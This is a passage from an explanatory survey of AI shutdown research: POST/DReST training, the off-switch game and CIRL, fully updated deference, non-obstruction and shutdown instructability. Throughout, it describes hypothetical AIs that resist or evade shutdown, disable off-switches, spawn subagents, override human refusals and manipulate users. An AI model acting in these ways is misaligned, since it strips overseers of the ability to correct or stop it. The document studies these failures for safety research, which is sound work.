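where λ is between 0 and 1, a is how often the agent has already chosen this length, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most it could collect at this length. Dividing by m removes the advantage of longer runs. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent chose the short length on its first two runs. On the third, the multiplier is 0.9 for another short run and about 1.11 for a long one. The agent would do best to alternate, but it cannot observe or remember which lengths it chose before, so the best it can do is choose at random.

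The researchers scored each agent on two measures. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length, in bits, so an even split between two lengths scores 1. Usefulness is the share of available coins the agent collects, given the length it chose. On 200 held-out grids, agents trained with DReST using two standard learning algorithms scored about 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality and 0.74 for usefulness. Agents trained with a conventional reward scored 0 for neutrality, and 0.67 and 0.64 for usefulness. The conventional agents had done better on the training grids, and Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random helped prevent the DReST agents from overfitting.

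The revised version of *Towards shutdownable agents* extends the test to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each training prompt offered a good and a bad option at each of two lengths. On new kinds of task, Qwen's average probability of choosing a long option fell from 0.995 to 0.487 after training, and Llama's fell from 0.789 to 0.502. Both models almost never chose the bad options.

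A harder test used 500 prompts in which a model could make a longer run more likely. Doing so always raised its expected score but lowered its score at each length, so a neutral agent would never do it.

| Model | Average probability of paying, before and after | Share of prompts where paying is the likeliest choice, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.62, 0.30 | 0.59, 0.01 |
| Llama | 0.42, 0.23 | 0.53, 0.00 |

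Llama moved further from an even split, so training did more than make the models erratic. But resisting shutdown about a quarter of the time is still far from never resisting it. Llama also became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score at every length, so it had learned something cruder than neutrality. In an earlier test with two options, a smaller model went from choosing to influence a human overseer 91% of the time to 47%, which is also roughly what random choice would produce.

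Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that robust POST might be as hard to instil as full alignment. Thornley expects it to be easier, because the rule is simple and trainers can directly observe the length of a trajectory. His case for POST over an aversion to tampering depends on that difference, and these experiments do not compare the two.

POST alone also doesn't guarantee that an agent won't create subagents. A reply published with the revised version concedes that a POST-agent would create them if doing so helped it enough at every trajectory length. The reply adds that exact copies would be neutral too, and that the agent would not give anything up to hide them in order to delay shutdown, so people would probably notice them.

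### What neutrality costs

Thorstad also objects that neutral agents perform worse. He compares them to a man who decides not to pay his taxes because, whether or not he goes to jail for tax evasion, he would be richer if he hadn't paid. The man ignores how paying affects his chance of going to jail. Similarly, a neutral agent does its best at each length but ignores its power to change the length. In the grid with coins worth 2 and 4, an agent that always presses the delay button collects 4, while a neutral agent averages 3. If the second coin were worth 100, the totals would be 100 and 51, but both agents would score the maximum of 1 for usefulness.

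Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense. They rely on Thornley's argument that under Neutrality+ an agent in an uncertain world acts like an expected-utility maximiser that is certain it cannot affect when it shuts down. Such an agent can do a great deal of useful work, and people can still give it more time by leaving it on. It is less useful when it would have to act to keep itself running. If a breakdown counts as shutdown, a neutral warehouse robot will not spend a minute getting out of the way of a forklift. The proposal makes some of this loss unavoidable, because an agent that extends its run whenever it could achieve more would also hide its shutdown button. Thorstad doubts that the danger is great enough to justify the loss of usefulness.

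Rubi Hudson, who has a rival proposal for making agents accept shutdown, objects that a POST-agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving shutdown as if it were certain. This happens because the Neutrality+ sum counts each length in full, however improbable it is. Suppose someone has pressed the robot's button, but the robot still has a one-in-a-million chance of running all night. An orderly shutdown is worth 3 if the shutdown works and 6 if it fails, while preparing for a full night is worth 0 if the shutdown works and 10 if it fails. The sums are 9 and 10, so the robot prepares for a full night even though it will almost certainly shut down. Designers can reduce the weight of some lengths, but a weight set in advance will not fall when the press makes that length improbable. If the weights followed the actual probabilities, including the robot's own effect on them, the robot would be maximising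 expected utility again and would gain by hiding the button.

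## The off-switch game: deference from uncertainty

A POST-agent accepts shutdown because it has no preference about how long it runs. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows that an agent with complete preferences that maximises expected utility can still strictly prefer to leave its off-switch alone. The robot in the game tries to maximise a particular person's utility without knowing what it is. If she reaches for the switch, the robot takes this as evidence that its plan was bad for her. Thorstad lists the game among the formal results that people use to argue that the shutdown problem is not so difficult.

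### The game and the proof

The robot is considering a single action and moves first. It can take the action immediately, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to allow the action or switch it off. Let U be the action's utility for her, and let shutdown have a utility of 0. The robot has only a probability distribution over U. The human knows U, and she allows the action if U is at least 0 and switches the robot off otherwise.

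Waiting therefore yields max(U, 0). Whatever U turns out to be, this is at least U, which the robot would get by acting, and at least 0, which it would get by switching itself off. The same holds for the expected values:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

If the robot thinks U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than acting or switching itself off, because acting would sometimes do harm the human would have prevented, and switching off would sometimes forgo a benefit she would have allowed.

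Suppose the warehouse robot finds a stack of boxes and considers clearing them away. With probability 0.6 the boxes are rubbish and clearing them is worth 10 to the operator. With probability 0.4 they are a customer's order and clearing them is worth −10.

| Robot's move | If the boxes are rubbish | If they are an order | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
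| Wait, and she never errs | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Wait, and she errs with probability q | 10(1 − q) | −10q | 6 − 10q |

In the first warehouse problem, the operator pressed the button with a fixed probability, so waiting was a mixture of the other two actions and could never be better than both. If she pressed at random 40% of the time in this problem, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and the robot would act. When she presses only to save an order, waiting gives a 0.6 chance of clearing rubbish and a 0.4 chance of shutdown. No mixture of acting and switching off gives that lottery, so the Independence axiom allows the robot to strictly prefer waiting.

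This robot is VNM-coherent, does not resist shutdown, and gains nothing by provoking it. This holds for any belief that leaves both signs of U possible, so it does not depend on exact tuning. The robot is therefore a counterexample to the claim that coherent planning always gives an agent a reason either to resist the switch or to get someone to press it. However, the example only shows this for an agent that is already trying to serve the person who holds the switch.

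Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model the game as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework they had introduced earlier. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds behaviour that earns a given reward. In CIRL a human and a robot share the same reward, but only the human knows what it is, so the robot has a reason to learn from what she does. Stuart Russell, a co-author, regards the off-switch result as an important step towards "provably beneficial AI".

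### An operator who makes mistakes

If the operator errs with probability q, waiting is worth 6 − 10q and acting is worth 2, so the robot defers only if q is below 0.4. More generally, if the robot gives probability p to the boxes being rubbish, and p is above one half, acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10q. The robot then defers only if q is below 1 − p, which is its own chance of being wrong. A robot that is 99% sure the boxes are rubbish therefore won't defer to an operator who errs more than 1% of the time.

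Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes the right result. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off-switch. For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they prove that the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action of utility U, and its slope π′ measures how closely her decisions track her interests. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The last term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. The robot should defer only if the first term outweighs that loss, which requires the robot to be uncertain enough and the human to choose well enough. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017)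 later characterised the robot's choice for arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and found that the choice depends on only five statistics.

Designers cannot fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

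Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) conclude in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, since a robot with a perfect model can always do better than one that obeys blindly. They also show that a robot whose model leaves out features that matter to the human is less obedient than it should be, while one whose model includes irrelevant features is more obedient.

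The game also has only one round, and asking has no downside. Freedman and Gleave (2022) examine both assumptions, along with human rationality, in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*. A robot that is off can no longer observe, learn or act, but this doesn't matter in a one-round game because there is nothing left to do. Suppose the warehouse robot could do later work worth 5 to the operator if it stayed on. Acting is now worth 7 and waiting is worth 9 − 11q, so the robot defers only while q is below about 0.18, instead of 0.4. Even if the operator never errs and there is no later work, a robot that is 99% sure about the boxes gains only 0.1 by waiting, so it will not ask if the interruption loses her more than that.

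### A robot with the wrong reward function

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey considers programmers who make a mistake in the reward function. A robot can take a safe action, worth 1 to the human, or a risky one, worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. There is a 10% chance that the programmers made a sign error, in which case the robot values the risky action at 2 + 52θ.

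A robot with the sign error thinks the risky action is worth 2 or 54. It prefers that action for either value of θ, so nothing she could teach it about θ would change its choice. In 5% of cases the robot has the error and θ is 1, and she loses 50. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, her expected utility is about −1. Carey then tries several ways of adding a shutdown option:

- If the robot decides for itself whether to obey a shutdown order, the faulty robot ignores it because it expects more from continuing.
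- If programmers hard-code obedience to the order, the human can ask for the safe action and shut the robot down if it takes the risky path. Her expected utility rises to 0.9.
- If the robot can also take a route that avoids the place where the order works, the faulty robot takes it, and her expected utility is negative again.
- If programmers give a large reward for shutting down, the faulty robot obeys, but a robot with the correct reward function for everything else shuts down too and does nothing useful.

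The proof of the off-switch result does not cover these cases because it assumes that the robot's beliefs about the human's utility are correct. Milli and colleagues had proposed a check for bad models, in which the robot obeys for a trial period and keeps obeying afterwards if its model fails to predict her orders. Carey describes a robot that passes this check even though it confuses a good action with a bad one and always performs the bad one. It predicts her orders perfectly because it treats the two actions as the same. If the good action is shutting down, the robot can then ignore shutdown orders permanently.

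Freedman and Gleave call misspecification a real problem, but point out that any method can fail if implemented wrongly and that Carey's argument did not lead people to give up on CIRL. This defence is weaker for a shutdown mechanism than for most designs, because people want an off-switch in case the rest of the system contains a mistake. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that programmers could verify separately and that would work despite large errors elsewhere. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) likewise concludes that an inaccurate prior undermines people's ability to correct important errors in CIRL agents.

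Turner's remark that an agent you can redirect to A already wanted to go to A also applies to the off-switch robot. It accepts correction because it already wants what the operator wants and thinks she knows more about what that is. Carey's faulty robot has a different goal, and knowing more about the operator's preferences does not make it share them.

### Learning enough to stop deferring

In the original game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. Suppose the operator errs 10% of the time, so waiting is worth 5. If the robot could disable the switch and then check her records to see whether the boxes are an order, it would get 6.

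The wiki entry *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes the entry as MIRI's response to Russell's research group at Berkeley. Suppose an AI considers three utility functions, one of which is correct, and no outcome scores well on all three. It believes that people tend to pursue the correct one. If they try to shut it down while it is pursuing the first, it infers that one of the other two is correct. It may then prefer to let them take over, even if they are less capable, because they will pursue the right goal.

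But if the AI can avoid shutdown, it does better to watch people until it knows which function is correct, then pursue that function more effectively than they could. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown now so that it will still be running later.

Giving the AI uncertainty that observation can't resolve probably wouldn't keep it deferential. The AI defers only because it thinks human behaviour depends on the correct utility function, which means it can learn about that function by watching people. If people behave in a way that serves all the remaining candidates fairly well, the AI can probably find something that serves them all better. If human behaviour has no connection with the correct function, the AI has no reason to defer. It will learn what it can from other evidence and then maximise an average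 of the remaining candidates, as if it had a fixed goal.

How much this matters depends on what the AI ends up believing about human preferences. An AI that correctly learned what people want would pursue it without supervision, though Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a human may still know a fact that shows its plan would be disastrous. The danger is greater if the truth isn't among the hypotheses the AI considers. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and isn't sure which colour that is. People could correct it about the colour, but no evidence about their preferences would make it give up paperclips.

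The wiki entry accepts that uncertainty about the goal is probably necessary for this kind of corrigibility, but argues that it isn't enough. The AI would also have to believe that, when people try to shut it down, its best conclusion will be wrong even after it accounts for their attempt. Nobody had found a way to write down such a belief.

### When each side has private information

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps a perfectly rational human who shares the AI's payoff. In the paper's main example, the human wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the available code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely,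 and not running the code has a payoff of 0.

| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 7/4, the best they can achieve. She can then also infer that the code is modern whenever the AI asks.

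Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always defer without loss if the human observes everything relevant that it observes, and that it never needs to defer if it observes everything relevant that she does. Between these extremes, giving her more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three system versions, the AI always asks if she sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the whole number, the AI runs one type of code without asking, because only then can they avoid the one disastrous combination and still run the code in every other case. Allowing the AI one additional message can also change its best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting.

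Garber and colleagues argue that people could object to these policies even though they maximise the payoff that the AI and the human share, because a payoff function may leave out some of what people care about, perhaps including a say in the decision. Their examples show that a rational human and a shared goal do not guarantee deference, though they leave open whether situations like these are common. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, claims exact corrigibility in a single round of this game, but for an agent with a separate utility for deference.

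### Listening without obeying

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth questions the comparison between deferring and learning. Neth starts from I. J. Good's theorem that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to update its probabilities correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reasoning exactly analogous to this theorem.

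Some agents have reasons to avoid free information. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may refuse evidence because it could be misleading, and an agent with imprecise probabilities may refuse it too. Exact updating is also computationally intractable in general, and Neth argues that an advanced AI would probably assign some chance to its own updating going wrong. Any such chance makes it rational to refuse free information in some situation. An agent that violates the Independence axiom may also lose its reason to consult people, so coherence can support deference here, although Yudkowsky saw it as an obstacle to accepting shutdown.

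Neth's other argument applies even to an ideal learner. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book Alice an expensive hotel. He thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90, so booking at once is worth 40. If Alice always answers correctly, asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob books without asking once ε exceeds about 1.2%. The threshold is low because a bad booking does little harm on average, while a wrong refusal loses a lot.

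Rob still values information in this case. With an error rate of 2%, deferring to Alice is worth about 39.7, while hearing her answer and remaining free to ignore it is worth 40. He would book the hotel whatever she said. Good's theorem gives him a reason to listen to her but not to obey her. This difference doesn't show up in the original game because Alice is never wrong there.

Neth agrees that if Rob's prior beliefs are reasonable, it looks sensible for him to ignore a refusal that may be a mistake, given how much a mistaken refusal would lose. But with a strange prior, the same reasoning could lead him to override a refusal that Alice meant. The off-switch game was supposed to spare programmers from having to write down people's preferences correctly. If people sometimes give misleading signals, programmers have to get the robot's prior beliefs about those preferences right instead,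 and Neth sees no reason to think that this is easier.

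## Non-obstruction as a weaker requirement

The off-switch robot defers because of what it wants and believes. In 2020, a year before he published the incoherence result, Turner set the agent's motives aside and asked how people benefit from being able to correct it. He answered that they can still get what they want even if the designers specified the wrong goal or people later change their minds. He used this benefit to define a requirement, calling an AI non-obstructive if turning it on leaves the human no worse off, whichever goal in a stated set the human has.

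### The on/off game

Turner illustrates non-obstruction with a game between a human and an AI. The human first decides whether to turn the AI on. If she leaves it off, she chooses between donuts and dogs. If she turns it on, the AI chooses among pancakes, donuts and dogs, and the game ends. She can't get pancakes without the AI.

A goal P assigns a payoff to each ending. Turner assumes a function, pol, that takes a goal and returns the plan the human would follow if she had that goal. Her attainable utility V_P is the payoff she can expect on goal P if she follows pol(P) and the AI follows its own policy. An AI is non-obstructive for a set of goals S if

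V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off) for every P in S.

Turner would allow a very small shortfall to avoid trivial counterexamples. Strictly, he would also want the condition to hold at every later point in the game, but he checks only the first move for simplicity.

The table gives payoffs for three goals the human might have. The last column is the best she can do with the AI off.

| Her goal | Pancakes | Donuts | Dogs | AI off |
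|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers pancakes | 10 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Prefers donuts | 5 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Prefers dogs | 6 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

An AI that always makes pancakes gives her 10, 5 and 6 on the three goals. With the AI off, she would get 4, 10 and 10, so the AI obstructs the second and third goals. An AI that always makes donuts obstructs only the third, and one that always produces dogs obstructs the first two.

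No fixed outcome works for all three goals, because with the AI off she gets donuts if she prefers donuts and dogs if she prefers dogs, and a single outcome cannot match both. Of the six ways to rank the outcomes without ties, the pancake AI obstructs four, while the donut AI and the dog AI each obstruct three. Once any of these AIs is on, the outcome no longer depends on what she wants, so how well she does depends on whether the designers guessed her goal.

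The AI follows one policy without knowing her goal, but her own plan depends on that goal, so the AI can avoid obstructing her by leaving her a choice. If it asks which ending she wants and then delivers it, her attainable utility is now 10 on every goal. Turner describes a general version in which the human states a goal on every turn and the AI takes the best action for that goal, taking into account what she will do. In theory, such an AI could serve almost any goal as well as any AI could.

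### From one goal to a landscape

Turner places non-obstruction on a scale of impact alignment, his term for alignment judged by what happens when people turn the AI on. Each label on the scale applies to one goal at a time.

| Label | Condition for goal P |
|---|---|
| Maximally impact-aligned | No other AI policy would give a higher V_P(on) |
| Impact-aligned | V_P(on) > V_P(off) |
| Non-obstructive | V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off) |
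| Impact-unaligned | V_P(on) < V_P(off) |
| Maximally impact-unaligned | No other AI policy would give a lower V_P(on) |

For someone who prefers pancakes, the pancake AI is maximally impact-aligned and raises her attainable utility by 6. For someone who prefers dogs, the same AI is impact-unaligned, and the donut AI is maximally impact-unaligned. The dog AI is the best she could have, and it is non-obstructive, but it gets her no more than she could get alone.

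Turner pictures an AI's effect on many goals as a graph, with the goals along the bottom and the human's attainable utility up the side. With no AI, the line is fairly flat, because people can make some progress towards most goals they might have. A powerful AI that maximises paperclips replaces this with a tall spike at the paperclip goal and almost nothing elsewhere. Turner thinks most policies that are optimal for some reward function have a similar effect. Designers who build a maximiser must therefore place the spike exactly at the human's goal, because a near miss leaves her with very little.

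A non-obstructive AI cannot produce this graph, at least over the goals in S. If it does not lower her attainable utility for any of them, it cannot lower the average either, whatever the goals' weights. Turner uses this average to measure a person's power, so an AI that is non-obstructive over a broad set of goals does not take power away from her.

Some researchers have tried to increase that power directly. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) traces much of this work to empowerment, the channel capacity between a person's actions and the states of her environment. Because empowerment is hard to compute, Du and colleagues substituted the variance of the final states that a random policy reaches. That proxy doesn't take goals into account, so an environment where small actions have widely varying effects could score well without helping anyone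 get what she wants. Turner's comparison avoids this problem, but it requires knowing what a person would do for each goal, which is much harder to find out.

### How it differs from corrigibility

An AI can be non-obstructive without being open to correction. Turner imagines one that hides, compensates people for the little energy it uses, and destroys itself when they build a friendly AI. People can't correct it because they can't find it, but turning it on leaves them no worse off. Another example is an AI that greatly increases people's ability to do what they choose and then leaves the future to them, but refuses any change to its own policy. This AI is literally incorrigible, though Turner thinks it would be odd to call it that.

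An AI can also be corrigible and still obstruct people. An AI that doesn't resist correction or manipulate anyone might still act so fast that it does the damage before anyone can shut it off. Corrigibility also doesn't guarantee that an AI behaves well before people correct it. Turner describes an AI that hurts one random person a day, does nothing else, and still counts as corrigible because it lets people shut it off.

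Except in the case of speed, Turner holds that satisfactory corrigibility towards a set of goals generally implies non-obstruction for that set, because an AI isn't corrigible enough if turning it on leaves people much worse off. This comes close to making the implication true by definition. Rohin Shah thought Turner was underselling corrigibility, because people can keep correcting a slow enough AI until it actively helps them, which is better than merely not being worse off. Shah pointed to a formal model of misalignment in which people have a strategy that guarantees a gain from a slow, correctable AI. Turner agreed that something like this was likely, but thought the exact conditions would depend on how intelligent the people are and which goals one counts.

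Turner still wanted designers to make AIs correctable, because designers can rarely know in advance that an AI will be non-obstructive over a wide set of goals, and they need a way to recover if they are wrong. On this view corrigibility is a means, and its failure matters only if it leaves people worse off. Someone who thinks people are entitled to decide for themselves would disagree, and would object to an uncorrectable AI even if it improved everyone's prospects. Non-obstruction can account for this objection only if S includes goals that give weight to having the decision.

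### Problems with the comparison

The definition compares the futures with the AI on and off, so whether an AI counts as obstructive depends partly on what would happen without it. Suppose a hostile AI is about to kill everyone and only a new AI could stop it. Attainable utility with the new AI off is then close to zero for nearly every goal, so the new AI counts as non-obstructive even if it kills everyone itself. The definition can also misclassify a friendly AI as obstructive if turning it on happens to set off a nuclear bomb through a long chain of accidents. Turner mentions both cases and accepts them as consequences of defining obstruction by what happens rather than by what the AI tries to do.

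Another difficulty, raised by a reader, is that if people left this AI off, they might turn on a very similar one, and if that failed, another. The AI would then be compared mainly with its own near-copies. Turner replied that the baseline should be read reasonably, as what the designers could achieve by their own efforts in, say, a month.

A short time limit also excludes from the baseline a hostile AI that would arrive next year. But it equally excludes anything the AI being assessed does after the limit. In his original proposal, Turner suggested measuring attainable utility over about a year. An AI that helps everyone for a year and seizes control in the thirteenth month would pass that test. It would fail over a longer period, but the baseline would then include the other disasters and the other AIs again, and estimating it would take much more guesswork about what people would have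 done.

The choice of S matters just as much. If S contains only the designers' present goal, non-obstruction requires the AI to serve that goal no worse than they could without it. An AI that rules as a dictator to serve the values people had when they built it could pass, though it would obstruct most other goals. If S contains every possible goal, no AI can pass, because turning on any AI obstructs the goal that no AI ever be turned on. Turner excludes such goals as silly. He would also accept an AI that obstructs people who want to torture others. These exclusions are sensible, but they bring value judgements back into a definition whose appeal was that designers would not have to state their values precisely.

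Whether an AI counts as non-obstructive also depends on how competent people are assumed to be in pol. If they were far more intelligent than any AI, even a paperclip maximiser might obstruct nobody, because they could easily work around it. If their competence is overestimated, an AI that harms them can count as non-obstructive. Suppose an AI hands its operator a panel of a thousand switches. Each goal has one setting that achieves it, and all the remaining settings cause a disaster. The panel would benefit an operator who could plan perfectly, but a real operator would probably cause a disaster.

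One critic argued that a realistic pol causes a different problem, because people make mistakes and some of those mistakes favour one goal over others. Suppose a woman has not worked out whether her real goal is P or Q, so she would follow the same plan for either. Her present plan achieves 100 on Q but only 40 on P. The AI knows of another plan that achieves 99 on Q and 90 on P, and she would switch to it if the AI told her about it. Because switching would lower her attainable utility on Q by 1, strict non-obstruction forbids the AI from telling her.

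The critic's greater fear was that an AI might foresee such a mistake and deliberately make its result permanent, to avoid spoiling the one goal that the mistake served well. Turner doubted that people would favour narrow goals so strongly by default. He also said he meant non-obstruction as a way to understand why people want corrigibility, not as a rule for an AI to follow. Both agreed that a margin would deal with the likely cases, for instance by requiring only 98% of the utility attainable with the AI off. The woman's new plan passes this test. A plan that achieved 95 on both goals would fail it, though she would probably want to hear about that plan too. The critic knew of no general way to set the margin.

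### Whether it rules out manipulation

Turner describes manipulation as steering a person towards a particular action regardless of her preferences. If someone asks an AI for help choosing shoes and would end up with blue ones no matter which colour she liked, the AI has probably manipulated her. It has also obstructed most of the preferences she might have had, so in this case requiring non-obstruction rules out the manipulation without a separate definition of manipulation.

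Non-obstruction rules out manipulation only when it leaves the human worse off on some goal in S. Suppose that without the AI, a customer would find shoes worth 10 to her, in whatever colour she likes. The AI talks every customer into the same blue pair, which is so well made that it is worth 12 even to someone who wanted red. Her preferences now make no difference to what she buys, which is how Turner describes manipulation. But her attainable utility rises on every goal, so the AI is non-obstructive.

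Turner claims only that non-obstruction prevents harmful manipulation, and the shoe example is consistent with that. But the informal idea of corrigibility forbids manipulating the programmers whether or not they benefit from it. One could add goals under which being manipulated is itself a loss, but that requires a definition of manipulation, which Turner had hoped to avoid. He suspected that trying to define manipulation directly starts from the wrong question.

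Stuart Armstrong observed that an AI needs to know something about human values to avoid manipulation in the strongest sense. In Turner's framework, this is because the AI must know which kinds of persuasion help a person act on her goals and which exploit weaknesses in how she plans, in order to avoid lowering her attainable utility on any goal.

### What this does to the anti-naturality claim

Non-obstruction does not assume that the AI has a utility function. Turner requires only that the AI have some policy, and he applies the definition to calculators and even to hiring decisions. Non-obstruction does not require strict corrigibility under both defaults, so his incoherence proof does not apply to it directly.

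The three-letter model from that proof shows how much weaker the new requirement is. Suppose the operator wants the agent to finish at one of the letters A, B or C. She gets 10 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. With the agent off, she could do the job herself and get 6. The agent gets 2 for ending in any blue state, where people have corrected it, and 1 for ending in any red state.

- If she is about to correct the agent, it accepts and goes where she sends it. She gets 10.
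- If she would have left it alone, it manipulates her into correcting it. As long as she still chooses the letter, she again gets 10.

This agent is not strictly corrigible, but it is non-obstructive for all three goals in both cases, and it has a fixed ranking of final states. It also doesn't need an exact balance of rewards, since any blue reward higher than the red one is enough. An agent that cares only about letters and prefers A would disable a correction to C, so an operator who wanted C would get 0 instead of 6.

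Coherent pursuit of a fixed goal is thus compatible with non-obstruction, at least in this small model. The agent still has the kind of incentive to manipulate people that Yudkowsky described, so this result does not refute him. The agent satisfies non-obstruction because its manipulation happens not to harm the operator. If the manipulation also determined which letter she chose, she could end up with 0.

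In his response to Turner, Shah stressed that all the concepts in the proposal concern actual outcomes in the world (impact), not what the agent is trying to do (intent). Shah cares about intent because he hopes that a property of how a mind works will hold in any environment the AI meets. An AI's impact has to be judged separately in each environment. For example, a paperclip maximiser locked in a box may obstruct nobody until someone opens the box. Shah contrasted non-obstruction with the broader notion of corrigibility used by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, which concerns how to design a mind so that it is likely to leave people in control wherever it operates.

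The anti-naturality claim is mainly about intent, since an agent can have reasons to resist or manipulate people without getting the chance to act on them. Non-obstruction therefore mostly addresses a different question. Turner's framework allows an intent version, in which an AI tries not to reduce people's attainable utilities, but that version needs an account of what the AI is trying to do, which may raise the same difficulty again.

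Carey and Everitt point out that definitions based on behaviour are easier to test, since nobody has to inspect the agent's internals or assume that it maximises utility. They restate non-obstruction for an agent with a single shutdown instruction. For each way the human's utility function could change, they specify how her behaviour would change with it, and they require the agent's policy to do at least as well for her as shutting the agent down would.

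Turner's baseline is never having turned the AI on, while Carey and Everitt's is shutting it down after it has begun to act. Suppose a warehouse would be worth 10 to its owner without any robot. A robot reorganises the shelves so that only it can find anything, which makes the warehouse worth 8 to her with the robot running and 0 if she shuts it down. The robot fails Turner's test because 8 is less than 10, but it passes Carey and Everitt's because 8 is more than 0.

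Non-obstruction, like corrigibility, may be hard to combine with goal pursuit. Turner conjectures that optimal policies for most reward functions leave people able to achieve one goal well but others poorly. If he is right, most maximisers are obstructive. Like his earlier counts of reward functions, this conjecture is open to doubts about which goals training actually produces. It is also unclear how far a designer can achieve non-obstruction without aiming for corrigibility. Michael Dennis, another AI researcher, suggested that corrigibility might be the only way to be non-obstructive, and Carey and Everitt proved a version of this for the shutdown case.

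## Shutdown instructability: obedience, vigilance and caution

To test Dennis's suggestion, Carey and Everitt needed a definition of corrigibility precise enough to compare with non-obstruction. Their variant, shutdown instructability, covers a single shutdown request and, like non-obstruction, concerns only behaviour and its results.

### The shutdown problem

Their example is a highly competent chatbot that its developers trained to maximise the time people spend talking to it. Some users value the conversation and others would be better off without it. The chatbot can steer the conversation so that a user doesn't ask to stop. If she does ask, it can open a new window and carry on.

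Carey and Everitt model such cases with causal influence diagrams. These are graphs in which each node is a variable and an arrow means that one variable directly affects another. Some nodes are decisions and some are utilities. A shutdown problem contains a path

D₁ → H → D₂ → S → U,

possibly with other variables in between. D₁ is the agent's first decision, such as whether to manipulate the user. H is the human's request, and H = 0 is a request to shut down. D₂ is the agent's second decision, whether to obey. S = 0 means that the agent and all its subagents have shut down, and U is the human's utility.

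Because D₂ and S are separate, the model can describe an agent that decides to obey but has already launched subagents that will not stop. It can also describe someone pulling the plug, which shuts the agent down whatever it decides. Unlike the off-switch game, the model does not assume that the human is even roughly rational. To apply the model to a longer interaction, one can treat the agent's decision at any moment as D₂ and everything it decided earlier as D₁.

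A causal model also shows what would happen if something outside it fixed one variable. The expression do(H = 0) means that a shutdown request arrives, whatever the human would otherwise have done. U_{S=0} is the utility the human would get if something forced the system off. This makes it possible to distinguish an obedient agent from a disobedient one even if nobody ever requests shutdown.

In the chatbot example, half of users want to continue and half want to stop. Continuing is worth 1 to the first group and −1 to the second, and shutting down is worth 0 to everyone. Users ask for what they want unless the chatbot manipulates them, in which case they ask for the opposite.

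### Three conditions

A policy is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If a shutdown request arrives, the system shuts down.
- Vigilance: with probability 1, the human requests shutdown whenever E[U | pa] < E[U_{S=0} | pa]. Here pa stands for the variables that directly affect her request, which are roughly what she knows when she makes it.
- Caution: E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0. Shutting the system down would not, on average, leave her below a neutral level of utility.

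Obedience rules out the new window, and vigilance rules out keeping a user from asking when she needs to. The table shows how these two conditions apply to four policies, the first and last of which Carey and Everitt discuss.

| Policy | Utility if she wants to stop | Utility if she wants to continue | Average | Condition it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect and obey | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | None |
| Manipulate and obey | −1 | 0 | −1/2 | Vigilance |
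| Respect and invert | −1 | 0 | −1/2 | Obedience |
| Manipulate and invert | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | Obedience |

The manipulate-and-invert chatbot gets each user to ask for the opposite of what she wants, then does the opposite of what she asks. It still satisfies vigilance, because E[U | pa] is calculated from the agent's actual policy. Under that policy, the agent shuts down for every user who wants to stop, so a user loses nothing by failing to ask for shutdown.

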